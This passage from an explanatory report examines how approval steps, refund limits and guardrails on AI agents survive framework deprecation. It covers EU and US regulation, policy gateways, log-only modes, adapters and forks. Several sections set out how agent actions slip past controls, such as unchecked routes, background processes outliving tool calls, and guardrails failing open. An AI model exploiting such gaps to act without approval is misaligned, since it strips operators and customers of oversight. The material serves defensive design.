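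The answer could change if the shop also offers a phone app with a refund chat. The act covers remote processing by the app's manufacturer if the app needs it to perform one of its functions, so the agent on the shop's server might count as part of the app.

The act applies more clearly to a company that sells a refund agent for other shops to install on their own computers. That company is a manufacturer. From December 11, 2027, it must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free ones, so that they don't compromise the product's security. The act's recitals suggest checking whether a component gets regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases and running extra tests. A manufacturer that chose a framework without checking whether anyone still maintained it would struggle to show due diligence.

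The manufacturer must also handle vulnerabilities in the whole product throughout a support period. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a vendor's summary, gives the minimum as five years, or less if people are likely to use the product for a shorter time. An agent first sold in January 2028 would therefore normally need support until at least January 2033. Microsoft has firmly promised to fix Semantic Kernel only until April 2027, so a manufacturer that used it could not count on Microsoft's help for any of those five years.

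### Reporting and updates

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, including in products already on the market. According to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited vulnerability, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the duty to report continues after the support period ends, although the duty to handle vulnerabilities does not.

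The act defines a vulnerability as a flaw that "can be exploited by a cyber threat", so a lost safety control may not always count as one. The failure of the LiteLLM guardrails that checked an empty text would probably qualify, because an attacker could have used it to get planted instructions past them. If an upgrade instead removed the approval step and a model sent a $620 refund by mistake, the manufacturer would probably have no exploited vulnerability to report, because no attacker was involved.

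The Cyber Resilience Act has its own definition of substantial modification, based on whether a change alters the product's purpose or increases the cybersecurity risk. A security update that reduces risk without changing the purpose does not count. According to the recitals, this exception usually covers updates with only minor code changes. Replacing an abandoned framework is harder to classify, because the manufacturer does it for security but may rewrite much of the product and create new routes for attackers.

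Under the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a substantially modified version counts as newly placed on the market. The law firm Linklaters adds that whoever makes or commissions the modification becomes the manufacturer. A reseller that rebuilt the agent on a new framework might become its manufacturer, but a consultant who only advised on the move would not. The Commission published its final guidance on July 27, 2026. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* notes that the guidance is not binding.

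### When the maintainer of a free framework leaves

The maintainers of a free framework often have few duties under the act. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have none. An organisation may be an open-source software steward if it gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and helps keep that software viable. Stewards can be foundations, or companies that publish software without monetising it.

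Under Article 24, a steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the effective handling of vulnerabilities. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) adds that stewards must report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities. Stewards can't put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on the software, and the act exempts them from its fines. Article 24 applies from December 11, 2027.

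A company that makes money from its framework may be a manufacturer. Whether it is depends on how it supplies the software, not on who pays the developers. A paid edition of a framework would probably be a commercial product, but Microsoft's funding alone would not make AutoGen one.

The act does not require a volunteer or steward to maintain a free framework for any minimum time. If the maintainer leaves, the manufacturer remains responsible for the finished product, including the framework inside it. According to Sorena's FAQ, a manufacturer can respond to a component losing support by patching it, replacing it, disabling the affected functions or reducing the risk in another way. A manufacturer that can't repair the refund agent's framework might, for instance, disable automatic refunds until it has moved to another framework.

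Normally, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must inform the maintainer and, where applicable, share its fix. Commission guidance quoted in *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches* makes an exception if the component has no maintainer, or if the manufacturer uses its own fork and no longer relies on the original maintainer. The exception spares the manufacturer a pointless report, but other users of an abandoned framework may not hear about the flaw.

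If the shop runs a free framework on its own website, there may be no manufacturer with a duty to fix it. In that case, the shop has to arrange repairs itself or switch to another framework.

Product liability could give manufacturers another reason to provide security updates. Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by a missing security update even if it was not at fault. But the directive covers harms such as injury and damage to property, so a shop that only lost money through unapproved refunds would probably have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

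### Agreeing on changes in advance

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices because they have their own safety rules. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can later make the authorised changes without a new application.

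The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact. The device has to keep its intended use, and the manufacturer has to follow the plan. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

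Suppose a hospital uses an agent that reads scan reports and proposes follow-up appointments, and a doctor must approve each proposal. The manufacturer's change control plan could cover a planned move from one named framework version to another. The tests would include scripted proposals to check that none takes effect without a doctor's approval, and that the agent stops if the approval service fails. If the move removed the approval step, the failed test would block the release, even if the agent proposed the right appointments.

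A plan could in principle cover a framework change, but the FDA's guidance mainly concerns changes to an AI model's performance, its inputs and, within limits, how people use the device. It does not use agent frameworks as an example. A plan also has to be specific, and one to "move to any suitable framework" would probably be too vague. If a maintainer leaves unexpectedly, the manufacturer may not have known in advance which replacement it would need. Plans therefore suit scheduled upgrades better than emergency replacements. Some minor framework changes need no plan, because the manufacturer can document why they do not require a new application.

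An update that follows its change control plan can still cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and others use the rating to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The first system's provider releases an update, covered by a change control plan, that makes the ratings more accurate. The update also changes the distribution of the ratings, so the other systems may receive values outside the range their providers tested. They could perform worse even though nobody changed them.

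Other US guidance addresses unsupported software. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, updated in June 2025, recommends that manufacturers list each software component with its end-of-support date and level of support, including whether it is actively maintained or abandoned. PyPI's default label does not make that distinction. For US federal systems, the standard catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires agencies to replace unsupported components or find another source of support. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. These measures help an organisation notice that a framework has lost its maintainers, but they don't test whether the approval step still works after the framework is replaced.

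### When accuracy stays the same but oversight disappears

The hiring agent that began sending rejections without approval kept the same purpose and accuracy. The AI Act's definition can still cover this change because losing human oversight affects compliance. But the act does not specifically require a provider to check each oversight step after changing a framework.

The vendor could also argue that it never lost compliance. The act requires effective oversight but does not generally require a person to approve every decision beforehand. If recruiters can still review the rankings and reverse a rejection, the vendor might call that sufficient, but a reversal could come too late for an applicant who has already accepted another job. The strength of the vendor's argument would depend on the means of oversight described in its original assessment.

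Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle some of this, but CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. CERRE suggests that they list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including replaced guardrails, altered filters and changes to human oversight. It also suggests a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. However, it warns against treating so many updates as substantial that companies stop improving their systems. CERRE's project received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable.

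Such a check could also reveal controls that stopped working without any action by the provider, such as a guardrail that fails open when OpenAI retires the model behind it. The definition refers to "a change to an AI system" but does not specify whether an outside service's retirement counts. The Cyber Resilience Act may help if the guardrail's failure creates a security flaw, but not if the guardrail only prevented mistakes. In its draft guidance on that act, the European Commission left the relationship between the two laws to possible later guidance.

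A provider can remove much of the uncertainty by writing the guarantee into its original assessment, for example "no rejection goes out until a recruiter has approved it". If the approval step later disappears, the provider will find it hard to argue that the system still matches the one it assessed.

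## Placing controls outside the framework, and other ways to keep them working

To keep its refund limit working after its framework is deprecated, the online shop can enforce the limit outside the framework, put an adapter between its code and the framework, or find someone to maintain the old framework.

| Option | What it preserves | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway with written policies | The rule, on any framework | One more service in the path of every tool call | A call takes a route around it |
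| Limit in the tool's own service | The rule, on every route to that tool | Separate code for each tool | The agent still holds a more powerful key |
| Operating-system sandbox | Limits on files, programs and connections | Setup on each machine | It can't tell a large refund from a small one |
| Adapter | The code that calls the control | Upkeep of the adapter | It accepts a setting without reproducing its effect |
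| Fork, paid support or private copy | The control as it is | A change of supplier, a fee or staff time | The new maintainer stops too |

### A refund request at the gateway

Suppose the shop puts its tools behind AWS's gateway and writes its rule in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids a request by a certain user for a certain tool, and can add conditions. Open Policy Agent (OPA), which has its own language called Rego, is a widely used alternative. The shop's only policy permits refunds of up to $500. When the customer asks for $620 back, four things happen:

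1. The model requests `issue_refund` with an amount of 620. The framework sends this to the gateway, the only address it has for the tool.
2. The gateway adds the customer's identity from the login token and passes everything to the policy engine.
3. The engine finds no policy that forbids the request, but none that permits it either. By AWS's rules, the answer is then a denial.
4. The gateway returns a refusal without contacting the payment company. The model can tell the customer that an employee will look at the request.

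The engine can only allow or deny, so it can't wait for the employee to approve a refund. To keep its approval step, the shop could add a policy that permits larger refunds when the token belongs to an employee. The employee would then send the $620 from an internal page.

If the engine can't complete a check, the safe outcome is to refuse the call. AWS warns that when a gateway uses session-based policies but lacks a permission those policies need, tool calls fail with an access error. The shop would then send no refunds, even for $20, until someone fixed the permission. Arcjet's framework wrappers also deny a call by default when Arcjet's service is unavailable, but a direct call to its `guard()` function lets the request continue and only sets a flag. The rule checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) let a tool call proceed if the check crashes, to avoid blocking legitimate calls, but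 that is a poor default for sending money.

Another advantage of written policies is that software can compare two versions of them. In an AWS example, a rule blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an administrator adds a condition so that it blocks them only on orders over 200 units. The change looks stricter, but an order for 73 units now gets the discount, and the analysis tool reports the new policy as "more permissive". The tool could also show the shop that `amount < 500` and `amount <= 500` differ, but not which one the shop meant.

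The policy is not completely portable. AWS's refund example refers to AWS's own user type and a specific gateway's address, so a shop moving to another Cedar-based product would have to change at least those parts and test the result.

### When the gateway is on but blocks nothing

AWS lets operators test a policy in log-only mode, in which the engine records its decisions but the gateway does not enforce them. During a migration, the shop could leave its old refund hook in place, run the new policy in log-only mode for two weeks, compare the two sets of decisions, and then start enforcing the policy.

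The danger is that the shop forgets the last step. *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a test by the Japanese IT company Classmethod in which a $2,000 refund went through in log-only mode. The gateway's ordinary log looked the same whether the policy would have allowed or denied a request. AWS now provides a separate count of requests that a log-only policy would have decided differently. But AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two switches with the same name, one for an individual policy and one for the whole engine. If the engine is in log-only mode, even policies marked `ACTIVE` don't block any requests.

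Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source policy engine that Microsoft (2026) released in April, has a similar weakness. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit denies an action if an error occurs during a check, but allows every action if it has no policies loaded. A dashboard can then show an agent as "governed" when no rule applies to it. Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies any action not explicitly permitted.

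A start-up test would catch both mistakes. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured which actions various controls check. Each run began with an action that the policy had to deny, and continued only if the control refused the action and logged the refusal. The shop could run the same check whenever its gateway restarts. AWS's *Policy integration* includes a suitable request, a $750 refund that should fail under a $500 limit.

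### Routes around an outside control

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. By their analysis, a simple gateway reliably checks only one of them, tool requests sent over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The gateway checks three if the operator also sends local tool servers' traffic through it. Controls inside the framework check five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check at least 13. Five routes, including background processes that outlive the tool call that started them, go unchecked in every arrangement without a kernel-level control.

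The researchers then ran 15 scripted actions, which covered four of the routes, and compared each control's records with an independent log from the kernel. In one arrangement, they combined Microsoft's toolkit, used as a gateway, with the permission checks of Pi, an agent program. Together these checked all seven tool-server calls, but the other eight actions, such as writing a file or opening a network connection, took effect unchecked. Adding a second control gave more information about the same calls but covered no new routes.

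For the shop, the most likely gap is a tool that runs inside the framework. If `issue_refund` is a Python function that contacts the payment company itself, its requests bypass the gateway. The shop would have to move the function behind the gateway and block the agent's machine from connecting to the payment company directly. Such a network block stopped the direct connections in Toyoda and colleagues' tests.

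Some policy engines that work with many frameworks still run inside the framework. In May, Microsoft (2026) showed its toolkit running as middleware in Agent Framework, in the same process as the agent. If the shop changed frameworks, it could keep its policy files but would have to reconnect the engine and test the connection.

A sandbox covers more routes but can depend on a particular version of the operating system. Toyoda and colleagues could load ActPlane, the kernel-level control, on only one of the three kernel versions they tried. On that version, it checked seven of the 15 actions and missed all the tool-server calls, because it inspects only the kinds of operation it has hooks for. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes one policy model that works with several kinds of isolation, so a team would at least not have to rewrite its rules when it switches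 between them.

### What an outside control does not know

The gateway receives the refund amount but not the conversation. If the customer asked to exchange a $400 grinder and the model mistakenly requested a refund, the call would look valid.

It also has to take some facts from the model. One of AWS's policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the model supplies that date in the tool call, so a manipulated model could give a false one.

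A basic policy also doesn't connect one action with the next. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so two refunds of $400 would both pass. Microsoft acknowledges the same gap in its toolkit. In its example, an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and to post messages can post the customer list in a public channel. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the policy engine a record of all the steps so far. The engine could then block an external action by a high-risk agent until the record contains a person's approval. But if the framework supplies that record, the control depends on the framework again.

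The design of an agent's tools also affects how well outside controls work. *Tether* (2026) compares policies for the same task in several languages. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, a policy written in a language called Dogwood can forbid it to upload a copy of a sensitive file. If the agent has only a general shell tool, each action is a line of text, and the policy can only approximate that rule. A narrow tool such as `issue_refund`, with a numeric amount, is much easier to control from outside the framework.

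Some rules don't concern tool calls. *NOMOS*, the policy compiler from the banking tests, leaves out rules about what an agent may say, so the shop would still need a guardrail to remove card numbers or stop the model from promising a refund. It could also put such rules in the system prompt. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared putting rules in the prompt with training a separate model to judge tool calls against a policy. The trained guard cut the success rate of attacks by 40 to 44% relative to the prompt alone and rejected fewer legitimate requests, but it is still far less certain than a fixed limit.

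### Limits held by the tool's own service

The shop could instead put the rule in a small refund service and give only that service the key to the payment company. The agent can request refunds from this service but can't send money any other way. The rule then applies regardless of which framework the agent uses or what route its request takes. The service can also look up the order date and add up earlier refunds itself instead of relying on the model.

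A shop's payment toolkit may not already do this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined the default settings of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents, and found that all three leave the developer who connects them to decide whether a call is authorised.

AWS objects that checks in each tool's code become hard to audit when a company has many tools. That is a good reason for a large company to prefer a gateway, but the shop has only one tool that sends money, so a single service is probably its best choice. The shop must also take the old payment key away from the agent. A policy engine may not detect a leftover key, and Microsoft says its toolkit does not track which keys an agent holds.

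### Outside controls have end dates too

A gateway or guardrail service is another dependency, and its maintainers can change or retire it. The LiteLLM guardrails that checked empty text ran in a gateway. When OGX moved its checks to an external moderation service, its users came to depend on whoever runs that service.

Oracle's cloud guardrails look for harmful content, prompt injection and personal data. Oracle's *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026) announced that customers can choose an exact version. Version 1.0.1, for example, detects harmful content and prompt injection more accurately than 1.0.0. Customers can also request a list that shows whether each version is active, deprecated or retired, with the relevant dates, including its end date.

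The shop could check this list every day and alert a developer when its version is deprecated. It would have until the retirement date to test a newer version on its own examples. If it named no version, it would get Oracle's default, and its guardrail could change even if the shop's code stayed the same. The shop would also need to find out in advance whether a request that names a retired version fails or gets a different one.

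### Adapters and compatibility layers

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is an adapter, code that translates between interfaces. It offers one interface to many guardrails, so a developer can replace one without rewriting the program around it. This helps when a guardrail loses its maintainer, but the guardrails aren't equivalent. According to the project's catalogue, *Guardrails*, some give a yes-or-no answer, one rates severity from 0 to 7, some score a text from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 against the developer's criteria, and others mark the offending words. Several are hosted services with their own end dates.

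If the shop replaces a yes-or-no classifier with the severity scale, someone has to decide whether a 3 should block a message. The direction of the scale can also change, because high severity is bad but a high score for following the shop's criteria is usually good. A developer who kept the old comparison might block good answers and send bad ones. The shop should run the new guardrail in log-only mode on real messages before choosing a threshold.

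A compatibility layer imitates an old interface on top of a new one. When Llama Stack deprecated its Agents API, Red Hat published a guide with several ways to keep old programs running. The simplest is to use a class in Llama Stack's Python client. Red Hat calls this class "a decent approximation" but says it does not exactly match the documented behaviour of the old API. Another option is a `LegacyAgent` class that stores an agent's configuration and turns old calls into new ones. Red Hat recommends `LegacyAgent` for teams with large test suites or several programs that rely on the old interface.

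An emulator can miss things the old server did automatically, such as applying an agent's shields. It could accept the same `input_shields` list and save it, but never send it to the new API. The program would run without errors, and its tests would pass unless one of them sent a forbidden message. Red Hat's guide covers approval and guardrails in separate examples, so a team that copies only the emulator should check whether it includes those controls.

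Compatibility layers can also be short-lived. TanStack's *Migration*, an earlier guide for users of its JavaScript library for AI applications, describes deprecated code that still converted approval requests in the old format. TanStack removed that code in version 1.0. Old requests can now appear as "unbound", and nobody can resume them. TanStack tells developers to upgrade the server and client together, and to finish or drop any paused runs. The control fails closed, since an unapproved refund is not sent, but a customer could wait a long time for it.

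*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) proposes a more ambitious solution, in which developers describe an agent and its limits in a format that isn't tied to any framework. Reviewers could then read the limits in one place instead of searching through code. Each framework would still need an adapter to read the format and enforce every limit, and that adapter could contain the same mistakes as any other.

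### Forks, paid support and foundations

AG2, which split from AutoGen in November 2024, provides the best evidence that a fork can keep a control maintained. Its older line, AG2 Classic, still has AutoGen's `human_input_mode` setting, which makes an agent wait for a person's reply. AG2 fixed the vulnerability CVE-2025-69872 in April 2026 (AG2, 2026), so the code around this control was still getting security fixes 17 months after the split.

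The fork also preserved the control's weaknesses. In the payments example in AG2's *Human in the Loop*, the instruction to ask a person about transactions above $10,000 is in the system prompt, so the check depends on the model following that instruction. AG2's newer line attaches approval to the tool itself with the function `approval_required()`. Teams that keep the familiar control by staying on Classic don't get this stronger one.

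Switching to the fork did not end the need to migrate either. In July, AG2 1.0 replaced the old framework with a redesigned one under the same package name, `ag2`. Wang and Wu (2026) warn in *ag2 1.3.4* that it is not a drop-in upgrade. Old programs fail on import, so the problem is easy to notice. Wang and Wu tell users with old programs to install `ag2-classic`, but AG2's *Release History* gives the package's name as `autogen`. After the confusion over `pyautogen`, a team should confirm who publishes a package before installing it.

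A company can also pay a vendor to patch an old version of the framework. The contract should specify whether the vendor will repair a control that stops blocking, because a promise of security patches may not cover a control that fails without being attacked. Or the company can keep a private copy of the framework and patch it itself. Open-source licences allow this, and it protects the company if the public package is deleted or hijacked, but someone has to watch for new flaws and fix code they did not write. For a small team, a private copy is more useful for gaining a few months to migrate carefully than as a permanent solution.

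Foundations make software projects less dependent on one company. OPA belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). When OPA reached CNCF's highest maturity level, *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) reported that it had maintainers from four organisations. In 2025, OPA's creators and many of their colleagues left Styra, the company behind OPA, for Apple. Their *Note from Teemu, Tim, and Torin to the Open Policy Agent community* said that the governance, licence and list of maintainers would stay the same and that monthly releases would continue. heise online's *Apple acquires developer of the Open Policy Agent* explains that the foundation already held the code.

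Companies that relied on Styra's commercial tools faced more uncertainty than users of the free OPA engine, because the paid edition of OPA had to go through a process for transfer to the community. Cedar has joined the same foundation. Membership makes it easier for others to take over a project, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

### What maintainers can reasonably do

AG2 also handled its deprecations carefully. In April it published a table of features due for removal, with replacements for most of them. The *Release Roadmap* named the version that would remove them, and users who depended on a feature could object. AG2 revisited its decisions in the next version, then removed the remaining features on June 26, ten weeks after the notice. AG2's *File Bug Report* directs people who find a vulnerability in the Classic line to a private reporting process.

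Ten weeks is short for a team that has to rebuild and test an approval step. AG2 also did not mark which of the features people might use for safety. For example, it replaced a set of rules about which agent takes over next. A shop could have used such a rule to pass large refunds to an employee.

A responsible deprecation would include:

- a dated notice in the repository, the documentation and the package's own page
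- a list of affected controls, with any differences in their replacements
- an error when a program requests a control that no longer exists
- a private contact for security reports, or a plain statement that nobody will answer them

Unpaid maintainers can't be expected to do all of this equally well. Posting a notice takes minutes, and so does saying that nobody will read security reports, which is better than leaving an address that no one checks. Adding an error usually takes a few lines of code, but some maintainers may hesitate because it will break running programs and bring complaints as they are trying to leave. They can limit the disruption by putting the error in a new major version, which won't reach users who have pinned an older one.

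The list of controls is harder to compile, because maintainers don't know how people use their software. Microsoft could hardly have known which teams relied on AutoGen's one-round default. But a volunteer can go through the features described as guardrails, approvals, sandboxes or logs and note what will happen to each. It would be unfair to expect volunteers to test every replacement or supply patches for years.

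Companies that promote a framework to paying customers can publish a fixed end date for security fixes, keep the old control until its replacement works, and provide a test that fails if the approval step is missing. AG2's schedule came from a project that Wang and Wu describe as run by volunteers, so a large company should offer at least as much.
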